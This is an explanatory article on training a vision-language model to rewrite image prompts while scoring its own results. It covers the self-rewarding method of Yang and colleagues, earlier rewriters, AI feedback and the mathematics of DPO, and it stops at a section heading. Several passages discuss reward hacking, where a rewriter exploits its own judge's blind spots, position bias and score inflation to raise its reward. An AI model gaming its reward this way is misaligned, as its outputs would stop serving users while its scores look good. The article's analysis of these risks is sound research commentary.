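# Vision-language models that rewrite image prompts and score the results themselves

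## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce very different pictures. Since 2022, several research groups have trained a second model, called a rewriter, to reword the user's prompt so that the image model handles it better. The rewriter learns from scores given to the resulting pictures. A separate model usually provides these scores, but in self-rewarding training the rewriter scores the pictures itself.

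In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a model that rewrites image prompts and, during training, scores the resulting pictures. In one example, they say the prompt "Astronaut rides horse" led the image model to draw an astronaut standing beside a horse. The rewriter expanded the prompt to "fantasy character portrait of an astronaut riding a horse" and added terms for style and detail, including "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website where illustrators post their work), "cinema 4d" (a 3D graphics program) and "8 k resolution". They report that the new picture is closer to what the user meant. The model scores each picture from 0 to 5 on three written scales: visual appeal, likely appeal to people given the text, and match with the user's original words. Training makes the model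 more likely to produce rewrites that score highly. After training, it no longer scores pictures and only rewrites the user's prompts.

### The parts and the objective

The image model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt produces different pictures, and the score of a single picture is an unreliable measure of the prompt. Yang and colleagues never train the image model, so every improvement has to come from changing the prompt.

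The method trains VILA-1.5, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model). The model acts as the rewriter when it receives a prompt and as the image judge when it receives a picture to score. An image judge that shares no weights with the rewriter is called an outside judge.

Reinforcement learning trains the rewriter to increase a number called the reward. The rewriter produces several rewrites of a prompt, each rewrite receives a reward, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The method only needs a score for the finished picture, so nobody has to write the correct rewrite in advance or calculate how changing one word alters the pixels.

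Reward alone is a dangerous target, since a rewriter can drift into odd strings of words that happen to score well. The usual remedy charges it for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a user's prompt from a collection $q$, $y$ is a rewrite, $p_\theta$ is the rewriter with weights $\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the rewrite. The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\,[p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the rewriter's own outputs, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a copy of the rewriter from before this training. The divergence is zero when the two models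 assign the same probabilities to rewrites, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model counts against reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a rewrite that the trained model produces ten times as often as the reference model adds a penalty of $0.5 \times \ln 10$, about 1.15 points of reward. The rewriter that maximises the whole expression multiplies the reference probability of each rewrite by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, so at this $\lambda$ one extra point of reward makes a rewrite about 7.4 times as likely relative to other rewrites. A rewrite to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, which is one reason the supervised warm-up training before the first round matters.

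The penalty measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, not whether the reward is right. With an outside judge, $r$ at least stays the same function throughout training. In self-rewarding training, the model's current weights compute $r$, so the reward function changes with each training round (sampling rewrites, drawing images, scoring them and updating the model). Yang and colleagues optimize the objective with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

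### Why wording matters, and how earlier rewriters learned

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trace the sensitivity to the text encoder, which has a small capacity in Stable Diffusion. Experienced users had adapted by writing the subject first and then a string of modifiers, such as artists' names, media and websites. Hao and colleagues had a language model rephrase such prompts as ordinary English. For instance, "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail" became a full sentence about a blue wolf that looks as if it belongs in a dieselpunk setting. The rephrased prompts were easier for a person to read but scored worse. Manually engineered prompts also often don't transfer from one version of an image model to the next.

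This evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. It shows that the clearest description was not the best prompt for those two models, which is why rewriters needed training against the image model's actual output. It doesn't show how much wording matters to image models with stronger text encoders.

Promptist, the rewriter that Hao and colleagues built, began as GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 360,000 pairs that they made from 90,000 human-engineered prompts, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from two automatic measures. One is the aesthetic score, a prediction of visual appeal that ignores the prompt. The other is the CLIP score, a similarity between image and text from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their descriptions. With $i_x$ and $i_y$ for the images from the original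 and the rewritten prompt, the reward before the KL penalty is

$$\big[g_{\mathrm{aes}}(i_y)-g_{\mathrm{aes}}(i_x)\big]+\min\big(20\,g_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x,i_y)-5.6,\;0\big)$$

The first part rewards the gain in looks. The second is zero when the CLIP score is 0.28 or higher and negative below that, so a score of 0.25 subtracts 0.6 points. Above 0.28, only better looks can raise the total, and greater fidelity to the user's text adds nothing. The CLIP score always compares the image with the original prompt $x$, because otherwise the rewriter could change the subject and still score as faithful. Even so, Hao and colleagues found that overlong rewrites sometimes gave attractive but misleading pictures, so they varied the permitted length at random during training to teach the rewriter to adjust it.

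In *BeautifulPrompt*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the formula with trained reward models. They assembled 143,000 pairs of plain and elaborate prompts, largely by having ChatGPT summarise elaborate ones, and fine-tuned a language model of 1.1 billion parameters on them. They then trained two reward models. One predicts the aesthetic score of the picture a prompt will yield, and the other predicts its PickScore, an estimate of which picture people would choose for a given prompt. The PickScore is averaged over eight images to reduce the effect of the random starting noise. The final reward weights the PickScore model at 0.7 and the aesthetic model at 0.3.

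Both reward models take only text as input, so reinforcement learning could proceed without generating images. Cao and colleagues also tried scoring the images themselves, but found training unstable and the gains small. The text-only approach needs a lot of data. Yang and colleagues report that the training set for these reward models had 7 million examples. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriter sometimes ignores part of the original prompt, and that errors may accumulate because they used several other models to help build the data.

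BeautifulPrompt also includes the prompt "Astronaut rides horse", which it turned into "Astronaut riding a horse" followed by tags such as fantasy, intricate and elegant. Yang and colleagues drew their warm-up pairs from the BeautifulPrompt data, so the corrected verb and the added tags may come entirely from that data rather than from self-reward. The example therefore illustrates the task but is weak evidence for the new training method.

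In the same year Rosenman, Lal and Howard (2023), in *NeuroPrompts*, trained GPT-2 on 600,000 human prompts and then by reinforcement learning, with the gain in PickScore as the reward. They also added an algorithm called NeuroLogic, which constrains the output during generation so that it contains at least one keyword from each of six groups (styles, artists, formats, perspectives, boosters and vibes). By default the program draws five random candidates for each group, but users can choose the keywords or forbid phrases, a control that the other rewriters lack. NeuroPrompts keeps the user's text as the opening of the new prompt and continues from there, so it can add detail to "Astronaut rides horse" but cannot correct it.

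### Four places a reward can come from

Yang and colleagues sort the possibilities by what produces the reward.

| Source of the reward | Example | Does the source change as the rewriter trains? |
|---|---|---|
| A formula fixed in advance | Promptist, by Hao and colleagues | No |
| A scorer trained on many ratings | BeautifulPrompt, by Cao and colleagues; NeuroPrompts, by Rosenman and colleagues | No |
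| A fixed outside vision-language model | A larger model that scores each picture on request | No |
| The rewriter itself | Yang and colleagues | Yes |

The first two rows differ only slightly, because Promptist's formula includes an aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings that others had already collected. The last column shows a clearer difference. A frozen scorer limits what the rewriter can learn, which is Yang and colleagues' main complaint about earlier work, along with the amount of data a reward model needs. Their own loop also relies on human judgment, since the warm-up examples for judging draw on human ratings as well as judgments from VILA-40B, a larger model of the same family.

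### AI feedback and self-rewarding language models

The fourth row combines two ideas from work on text. The older one is AI feedback, the use of a model's scores or preferences in place of human ratings. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices and train a language model against it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. They showed a model two answers and one of about ten written principles, asked which answer fitted the principle better, and trained on the choices. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as good as, or better than, one trained with human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues also warned that automated supervision can obscure how decisions are made, and that it works only while the supervising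 model keeps up with the supervised model's abilities and remains aligned with the intended goals.

Bai and colleagues had mixed human and AI labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the model it started from 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. They split evenly when comparing the two trained models directly. After a correction for longer answers, the figures fell to 59% and 61%, still close to each other. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

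Their study also includes something close to self-reward. For helpful dialogue, the model that gave the scores was the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) that training started from, and raters still preferred the result 66% of the time. The scoring copy stayed frozen, though, so its scoring could not improve.

Larger models were better judges. The largest labeller that Lee and colleagues tried agreed with human preferences on summaries 78.0% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%. When the order of the answers was swapped, the smallest still chose the one in the same position in 56% of cases. This is a constraint on self-rewarding training, where the judge can be no larger than the model one has the resources to train. Yang and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because they lacked the memory and computing power to train a model as large as VILA-40B.

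*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, represents AI feedback by replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. This substitution raises the questions of how closely the model's preferences match people's and how the model's bias affects everything trained on its feedback.

The second idea is to let the judge learn. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 language model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new instruction, the model then wrote four answers and graded each one out of 5 three times. Each answer's score was the average of its three grades. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, and DPO on several thousand of these pairs produced the next model, which repeated the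 procedure. Iteration 1 is the fine-tuned starting model, so three iterations include two rounds of training on the model's own scores.

The model's win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The paper became influential because the model also improved as a judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the later rounds contained no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also grades better, because grading is itself a matter of following instructions.

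Before it saw any grading examples, the model agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Examples filtered against human rankings added 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0. The wording of the grading instructions mattered more than either. Replacing the paper's rubric with a different five-point rubric lowered the same model's agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%.

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They ran three iterations in a single setting and expected the improvement to level off. Average answer length more than doubled, which may have inflated the scores, since judges tend to favour long answers. The team did not study whether reward hacking, in which the reward rises because of the judge's errors, could occur in their loop. Gains on mathematics and logical reasoning were small or absent.

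The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. The reasoning is that a judge that stops improving limits the feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. Yang and colleagues include a similar step. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but its analysis uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer as the reward, rather than a written judgment of an image.

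The original explanation fits images somewhat less well than text. In the text version, the model grades the same kind of thing it writes. In Yang and colleagues' version, the model writes prompts, a frozen image model turns them into pictures, and the first model grades the pictures. Practice at adding style terms to a prompt does not obviously train a model to notice whether a picture is well composed or whether the astronaut is on the horse, so any improvement in its judging needs to be measured.

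Having the model score its own results takes little effort and avoids collecting millions of ratings for a separate reward model. Its judgment may also improve as it learns to rewrite prompts. But if it overlooks a horse's fifth leg or overrates glowing fantasy scenes, the rewriter isn't penalized and may learn to produce more such images. The KL penalty does not correct this, because the reference model started with the same blind spots.

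## Preparing one model to rewrite and to judge

The blind spots that the model takes into its self-rewarding rounds depend largely on its warm-up training. In this step, Yang and colleagues train VILA-1.5 to reproduce about 156,000 example answers. Roughly 104,000 of these are rewritten prompts, 32,000 are evaluations of pictures, and 20,000 are judgements of how good an evaluation is. All of them train the same weights with the same loss:

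$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, with pictures where the task needs them, and $y$ is the example answer. The loss falls as the model assigns the example answer a higher probability. Because $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum over the words of the answer, each word counts equally. An evaluation contains two scores and two written explanations, so training on evaluations mostly teaches the model to write explanations, and only a small part of it teaches the model to choose scores.

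### The rewriting pairs

The 104,487 rewriting pairs come from BeautifulPrompt. Cao and colleagues started from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion and the resulting pictures. They sorted the prompts into good and poor by length and whether they contained certain tags, then used other models to produce the missing half of each pair. ChatGPT summarised 134,000 good prompts, and the captioning model BLIP described the pictures from another 7,000. For the remaining 2,000 pairs, ChatGPT expanded poor prompts into better ones.

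The instructions for the summaries shape what the rewriter learns. Cao and colleagues told ChatGPT to use ten words or fewer and to leave out adjectives, artists' names and terms such as "highly detailed" and "8k". In one of their examples, a long description of a derelict spaceport in the manner of the painter Caspar David Friedrich became "abandoned urban building". A rewriter trained to turn these summaries back into the original prompts learns to restore what ChatGPT removed, so it tends to add artists' names and quality tags even before it receives any reward.

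Cao and colleagues then discarded pairs whose prompts differed too much in meaning, and pairs whose elaborate prompt produced pictures with a low aesthetic score. Yang and colleagues use the same score as one measure of their results, so the warm-up data already favour prompts that do well on it. Cao and colleagues concede that some of the remaining pairs still match poorly in meaning, and a rewriter can learn from these to drop or change part of the request.

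### Three scales for a picture

Yang and colleagues wrote a template for each of the three 0-to-5 scales, and each template requires a written explanation with every score.

| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | No balance or visual appeal | Strong quality, perhaps with small flaws | Perfect balance, harmony and creativity |
| Alignment with the text | None of the objects in the text | Most objects present, many counts and relations correct | Every object, count and relation correct |
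| Human preference | Repulsive, or irrelevant to the text | Average appeal, text conveyed acceptably | Extremely attractive, clear and moving |

Only the aesthetics template leaves out the user's original text. For the preference scale, which Yang and colleagues call a "pick score", the model reads a description of what people like and estimates how much they would like the picture. It doesn't run the PickScore program.

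The reward is the sum of the three scores, and it counts visual appeal more than once because the preference template defines attractiveness by colour, composition, lighting, style and detail, which largely repeats the aesthetics scale. Suppose a user asks for an astronaut on a horse. A striking picture of an astronaut standing beside the horse might score 5 for aesthetics, 2 for alignment and 4 for preference, while a plainer picture with the astronaut on the horse might score 3, 5 and 3. Both total 11, so the reward doesn't favour the picture that matches the request.

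Yang and colleagues describe the explanations as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through its reasons before answering. However, the output format puts each score before its explanation. Because a language model writes its output in order, the explanation of the first picture can influence the score of the second, but no explanation can influence the score it accompanies. Putting the explanation first would be an easy change to test.

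### The raw prompt's picture as a reference

During training, the model receives two pictures at a time, one generated from the user's raw prompt and one from a candidate rewrite. Yang and colleagues include the raw prompt's picture so that the model scores every rewrite against the same baseline. If the raw prompt's picture scores 2, for example, a clearly better picture from any rewrite should score at least 3. Without this baseline, the model might score some rewrites more strictly than others.

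The setup makes only partial use of this reference. The templates instruct the model to evaluate the two pictures independently, which discourages comparison. Yang and colleagues also don't describe subtracting the raw picture's score from the candidate's, as Promptist did with its aesthetic score. If the raw picture scored 1 and the candidate 3 in a strict run, and they scored 2 and 4 in a lenient run, the difference would be 2 both times, while the candidate's own score would change by a point.

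The reference also affects position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a picture because of where it appears. A simple model of the score for candidate $i$ is

$$s_i=q_i+c+b_{k(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

where $q_i$ is the score the picture deserves, $c$ is the effect of the reference picture, $b_{k(i)}$ is the bonus for appearing in position $k(i)$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. Training depends on which candidate scores higher, and the difference between two candidates is

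$$s_i-s_j=(q_i-q_j)+(b_{k(i)}-b_{k(j)})+(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)$$

The effect of the reference cancels as long as both candidates are compared with the same raw picture. The position bonus cancels if both candidates appear in the same position, or if the model scores each candidate in both positions and averages the results. Suppose the second position adds one point. Pictures that deserve 3 and 4 score 4 and 5 if both appear second, so the better one still scores higher. If only the weaker picture appears second, both score 4.

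Keeping the candidate in a fixed position does not always cancel position bias. The scale stops at 5, so if the position adds a point, pictures that deserve 4 and 5 would both score 5. The bias may also be stronger when two pictures are close in quality, in which case candidates close to the reference in quality would get a different bonus from the rest. Yang and colleagues rely on an instruction that order must not affect the scores, and they don't specify which position the candidate takes or report measuring position bias. The position bias of the smallest labeller in Lee and colleagues' study suggests that a small judge needs a swap test as well as an instruction.

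### How VILA-40B wrote the evaluations

To learn to use the scales, the model needed examples of pictures with scores and explanations. Existing datasets recorded which pictures people chose but not why, so Yang and colleagues had VILA-40B write the scores and explanations. They gave it two pictures, the scoring instructions and a hint about which picture people had chosen, and kept its response only if the two scores agreed with that choice. The printed templates contain no such hint, so the smaller model presumably learns to produce the same evaluation from the pictures alone.

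The filter checks only that the scores rank the two pictures in the same order as the human choice. If a person preferred the left picture, scores of 4 and 3 pass, and so do 5 and 0. VILA-40B therefore determines what counts as a 3 or a 4.

The cue also makes the filter less demanding than it sounds, because VILA-40B can give the same answer as the cue without detecting any difference between the pictures. The filter removes responses that contradict the cue but does not check whether their explanations are true. Without the cue, agreement would have been better evidence of judgement, but the filter would have removed many of the hard pairs, which are the most useful for training a judge.

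Many of the pairs were probably hard to judge. One source was the *Pick-a-Pic* dataset (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), which was collected through a web application. A user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again. The *Pick-a-Pic* training set contains 583,747 of these comparisons, from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts.

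Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices. These annotators scored 68.0% and a random baseline scored 56.8%, with partial credit for ties. Kirstain et al. point out that the annotators did not know what the users had in mind when they wrote the prompts. VILA-40B did not know either, so when it explained a choice that depended on the user's intention, it had to supply its own reason. The smaller model then learned that reason as if it were the user's.

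Yang and colleagues call their other source of known answers "the aesthetics training set" and don't identify it. Using a separate source for aesthetics makes sense, because an aesthetics predictor did no better than the random baseline at predicting the choices in Pick-a-Pic. They also generated pictures from the prompts in the rewriting pairs and had these scored, but they don't explain what served as the known answer. They mention no labels for alignment alone, so the alignment scale, which should catch an astronaut standing beside the horse, has the least human evidence to support it.

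### Teaching the model to judge an evaluation

The remaining 20,000 examples teach the model to grade evaluations. The template shows two pictures and two evaluations of them, labeled A and B. The model gives each evaluation a whole-number score from 1 to 5, with an explanation, on relevance, accuracy, objectivity, clarity and completeness. Yang and colleagues print one version of the template for evaluations of aesthetics and one for evaluations of human preference, but none for alignment.

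The researchers made each example by pairing a response from VILA-40B with an irrelevant one and having VILA-40B grade both. They kept the example if the original response received the higher grade. This check could be less reliable if models favour their own text, because VILA-40B was grading its own response.

The contrast in the warm-up data is also easy to spot. Recognising that a comment has nothing to do with a picture of a castle takes much less skill than deciding whether the castle deserves a 3 or a 4. In the self-rewarding rounds, the model has to choose between its own evaluations of the same pictures, most of which will be relevant. The warm-up data, as Yang and colleagues describe them, do not train it to make this finer choice. Clarity and completeness are also qualities of the writing, so the model could choose a fluent evaluation with the wrong score over a brief one with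 the right score.

While preparing these data, Yang and colleagues noticed that most pictures from rewritten prompts scored 3 or 4. A model trained only on such examples could do well by answering 3 or 4 for every picture, but would then struggle to rank rewrites. The team added raw prompts to make the scores more even. This should help the model use the lower part of the scale. But if most low scores belong to pictures from raw prompts, the model may also learn to give low scores to pictures without dramatic light and fine detail, even when the user wanted a plain picture. Comparing its scores for plain and ornate pictures that people like equally would show whether it had learned this.

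### What people and other models supplied

Yang and colleagues describe the rewriting pairs as human-annotated, while Cao and colleagues describe their method as free of manual labelling. Both descriptions are partly right. People wrote the elaborate prompt in about 141,000 of the 143,000 original pairs, but they wrote it to generate an image, and nobody labelled it as a good rewrite. The evaluations rely more directly on human judgement.

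| Warm-up data | From people | From other models |
|---|---|---|
| 104,000 rewriting pairs | Nearly all the elaborate prompts | Most plain prompts, from ChatGPT and BLIP; automatic filtering |
| 32,000 evaluations | Choices from Pick-a-Pic; labels from the aesthetics set, if people made them | Scores and explanations from VILA-40B |
| 20,000 judgements of evaluations | Nothing directly | Good responses and grades from VILA-40B |

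Yang and colleagues don't report how many human choices they used. If each evaluation were based on one choice, the total would be about 32,000, or between 5% and 6% of the number in Pick-a-Pic. The actual total could be lower, since some evaluations may concern pictures that nobody rated, or higher, since human choices were also used for responses that failed the filter.

Yang and colleagues claim in a figure caption that the model improves during training "without any external sources or models". The caption refers to the self-rewarding phase, where the claim is accurate for the reward, because no other model scores the pictures and no new human ratings are added. Even in that phase, though, Stable Diffusion draws the pictures and the raw prompts come from existing data. The claim is wrong for the method as a whole, because VILA-40B shaped every judging example in the warm-up, and without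 those examples the smaller model would start the self-rewarding rounds as a much weaker judge.

The method needs nothing like the 7 million reward-model examples that Yang and colleagues count for BeautifulPrompt, a figure that Cao and colleagues' own BeautifulPrompt paper doesn't give. Cao and colleagues got the scores for those examples from PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, not from human raters, so each extra example took computing time but no human work. The human labels are in the data that trained those two scorers. PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic, so both methods depend on the same users' choices.

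The other stages show little or no saving over BeautifulPrompt. Yang and colleagues used 156,000 warm-up examples, compared with 143,000 for BeautifulPrompt and 360,000 for Promptist, the rewriter by Hao and colleagues. For reinforcement learning, they list 40,000 examples each for their own method and BeautifulPrompt, and 90,000 for Promptist. Their 40,000 include 10,000 prompts used in both rounds and 10,000 model-generated evaluations, which leaves 20,000 different prompts. Their claim that the model needs only 20,000 training examples leaves out the warm-up. Promptist needed no reward-model training either, since it used a fixed formula. The self-rewarding method also trains a model about seven times the size of BeautifulPrompt's and has to generate images throughout training, which BeautifulPrompt avoided.

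For ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion, a developer who wants to avoid training a reward model can download PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues trained it in under an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. Collecting half a million human choices took more work, and they have published those as well. Needing fewer human comparisons would matter more for pictures that have no such dataset, such as technical diagrams. A developer might collect tens of thousands of comparisons for diagrams instead of hundreds of thousands, provided that a larger model could already write sound evaluations of them.

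## Running the training rounds

After the warm-up, Yang and colleagues run two self-rewarding rounds. Each round has eight steps:

1. The model writes eight rewrites of each raw prompt. It samples them at a temperature of 0.9 (a higher temperature gives more varied wording) and picks each next word only from the likeliest options that together hold 90% of the probability.
2. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a picture from each rewrite in 20 denoising steps, a number that keeps the drawing fast.
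3. The model scores each picture for aesthetics, human preference and alignment. It scores three times with the same sampling settings, and each scale's result is the average of the three readings.
4. The three averages add up to a total between 0 and 15.
5. The rewrite with the highest total becomes the winner of a preference pair, and the rewrite with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two totals are equal, the prompt gives no pair.
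6. The model rates its own written evaluations of pictures, and the best and worst of these form a second kind of pair.
7. DPO trains the model on the pairs for four epochs (complete passes through the data), in batches of 32 and with a setting called $\beta$ at 0.1.
8. The updated model takes over as rewriter and judge for the next round.

The first round uses 10,000 prompts, and the second uses 20,000, including the original 10,000. Yang and colleagues say they "expanded the dataset" between rounds. This could mean that the model wrote and scored new rewrites for the old prompts, or that the second round reused the old pairs, which would still have the first judge's scores.

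If every prompt gets eight new rewrites in each round, the two rounds need 240,000 pictures. The model also evaluates each picture nine times, with three readings on each of three scales, which makes 2.16 million written evaluations in total. The training is small by comparison, with 30,000 rewriting pairs seen four times in batches of 32, or 3,750 updates of the weights.

The three readings reduce the randomness in the scoring but not in the picture. Yang and colleagues describe generating one picture per rewrite, so a good rewrite can lose because its picture started from unlucky noise. If the picture and the reading each add a variance of 1 to a score, averaging three readings of one picture leaves a variance of $1 + 1/3$, about 1.33, while averaging one reading of each of three pictures leaves $2/3$. Both options use three readings, but the second requires generating two more pictures.

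### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

A preference pair records which rewrite won. To learn from it, DPO needs a formula that connects rewards to wins, and it uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that rewrite $y_1$ beats rewrite $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each rewrite has a 50% chance of winning. The rewrite with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2.

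Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best model under the KL penalty, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled. (Their $\beta$ is the penalty weight $\lambda$.) Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible rewrite, but it is the same for all rewrites of one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The loss then contains only probabilities that the two models can compute:

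$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The first logarithm inside the brackets, the winner's log-ratio, is positive if the trained model is more likely than the reference model to produce the winner. The second is the same quantity for the loser. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into the probability that the winner beats the loser, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

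With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 to give a margin of 1, whereas a difference of 2 would be enough at 0.5.

Each pair's influence on the model's weights is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that omitting this scaling factor can cause a language model to degenerate.

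### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the model produces eight rewrites of "Astronaut rides horse", and their pictures receive total scores of 9, 12, 8, 13, 10, 7, 12 and 9. The rewrite with 13 becomes the winner and the rewrite with 7 becomes the loser. The other six are not used further.

Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0)=-\ln 0.5=0.693$. Training then raises the winner's log-ratio by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5. The margin becomes $0.1\times(5-(-5))=1$, and the loss falls to $-\ln\sigma(1)=-\ln 0.731=0.313$.

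A log-ratio of 5 means that the model has become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely to produce that exact rewrite. This takes only a small change at each word. In a rewrite of 35 words, each word needs to become about 15% more likely on average.

The loss would also be 0.313 if the winner's log-ratio fell to −5 and the loser's to −15. DPO compares the two rewrites with each other, so it doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes more common. The model could shift probability to an unscored third rewrite.

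The totals don't appear in the loss either. Totals of 13 and 7 produce the same training signal as totals of 10.3 and 10, although the second pair might easily reverse order if the model scored the pictures again. Bradley–Terry allows for such reversals, but the method records each pair once, with one winner. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the formula has no built-in stopping point. Keeping the model near its starting point depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of epochs.

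Yuan and colleagues, whose text method this loop is based on, saved a copy of their model every 200 steps. To decide when to stop training, they had Claude 2, an outside model, compare each copy's answers with those of the previous copy. Yang and colleagues train for a fixed four epochs and mention no such check.

They also don't say which reference model the second round uses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, which loosens the penalty. If the reward stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, two rounds with a reset would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{2r/\beta}$, the same result as one round with $\beta$ cut in half. Keeping the warm-up model as the reference would penalize the total drift from it.

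### Training the judge on its own evaluations

The pairs described so far train the model to rewrite and contain no examples of scoring. They may still change how it scores, since both tasks use the same weights. The second kind of pair trains the model to score directly.

The model receives two pictures and two of its own written evaluations of them. It rates each evaluation from 1 to 5, using the template from the warm-up. The higher-rated evaluation becomes the winner and the other the loser, and training uses the same DPO loss, with the pictures and scoring instructions as the input. Suppose one evaluation gives a picture of an astronaut standing beside a horse 2 for alignment, and the other gives it 4. If the model rates the first evaluation higher, training makes a score of 2 more likely for that picture. If both evaluations give it 2, training can only change how the model words its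 explanation.

Yang and colleagues list 10,000 examples of this kind. They describe the chosen evaluations as the "most and least confident", although the template contains no question about confidence. They don't report how many evaluations of each picture the model compares, or whether it compares them in both orders. No human chooses the evaluations at this point, so the judge improves only if the model can recognise a good evaluation more reliably than it can write one.

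*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful version for text. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and judges every answer 11 times. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues select the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The model then compares the judgements of this answer two at a time, in both orders, and a correction gives less weight to wins in whichever position wins more often. These results are used to give each judgement an Elo rating, as in chess rankings. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form the pair, unless the winning judgement is too long.

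Training ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to have improved the answers.

The evidence that it produced a better judge is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the model agreed with the ranking 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after the fourth round. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance. On pairs that the model chose itself, it reached 64.5% agreement after four rounds, compared with 64.4% for the version without judge training. Agreement with human rankings rose early but did not keep rising.

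The model also developed strong biases when it rated judgements. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. When two judgements gave the same score, the model's preference for the one it saw first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say that position bias prevented further improvement in the third.

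A similar shift would weaken the image loop. If most pictures scored close to 15, small random differences in the totals would decide the winner. Yang and colleagues do not report how their model's scores changed between rounds, so it is unclear whether this happened. Anyone repeating the method could check by having the model score the same set of pictures after each round.

### The written objective and the actual training

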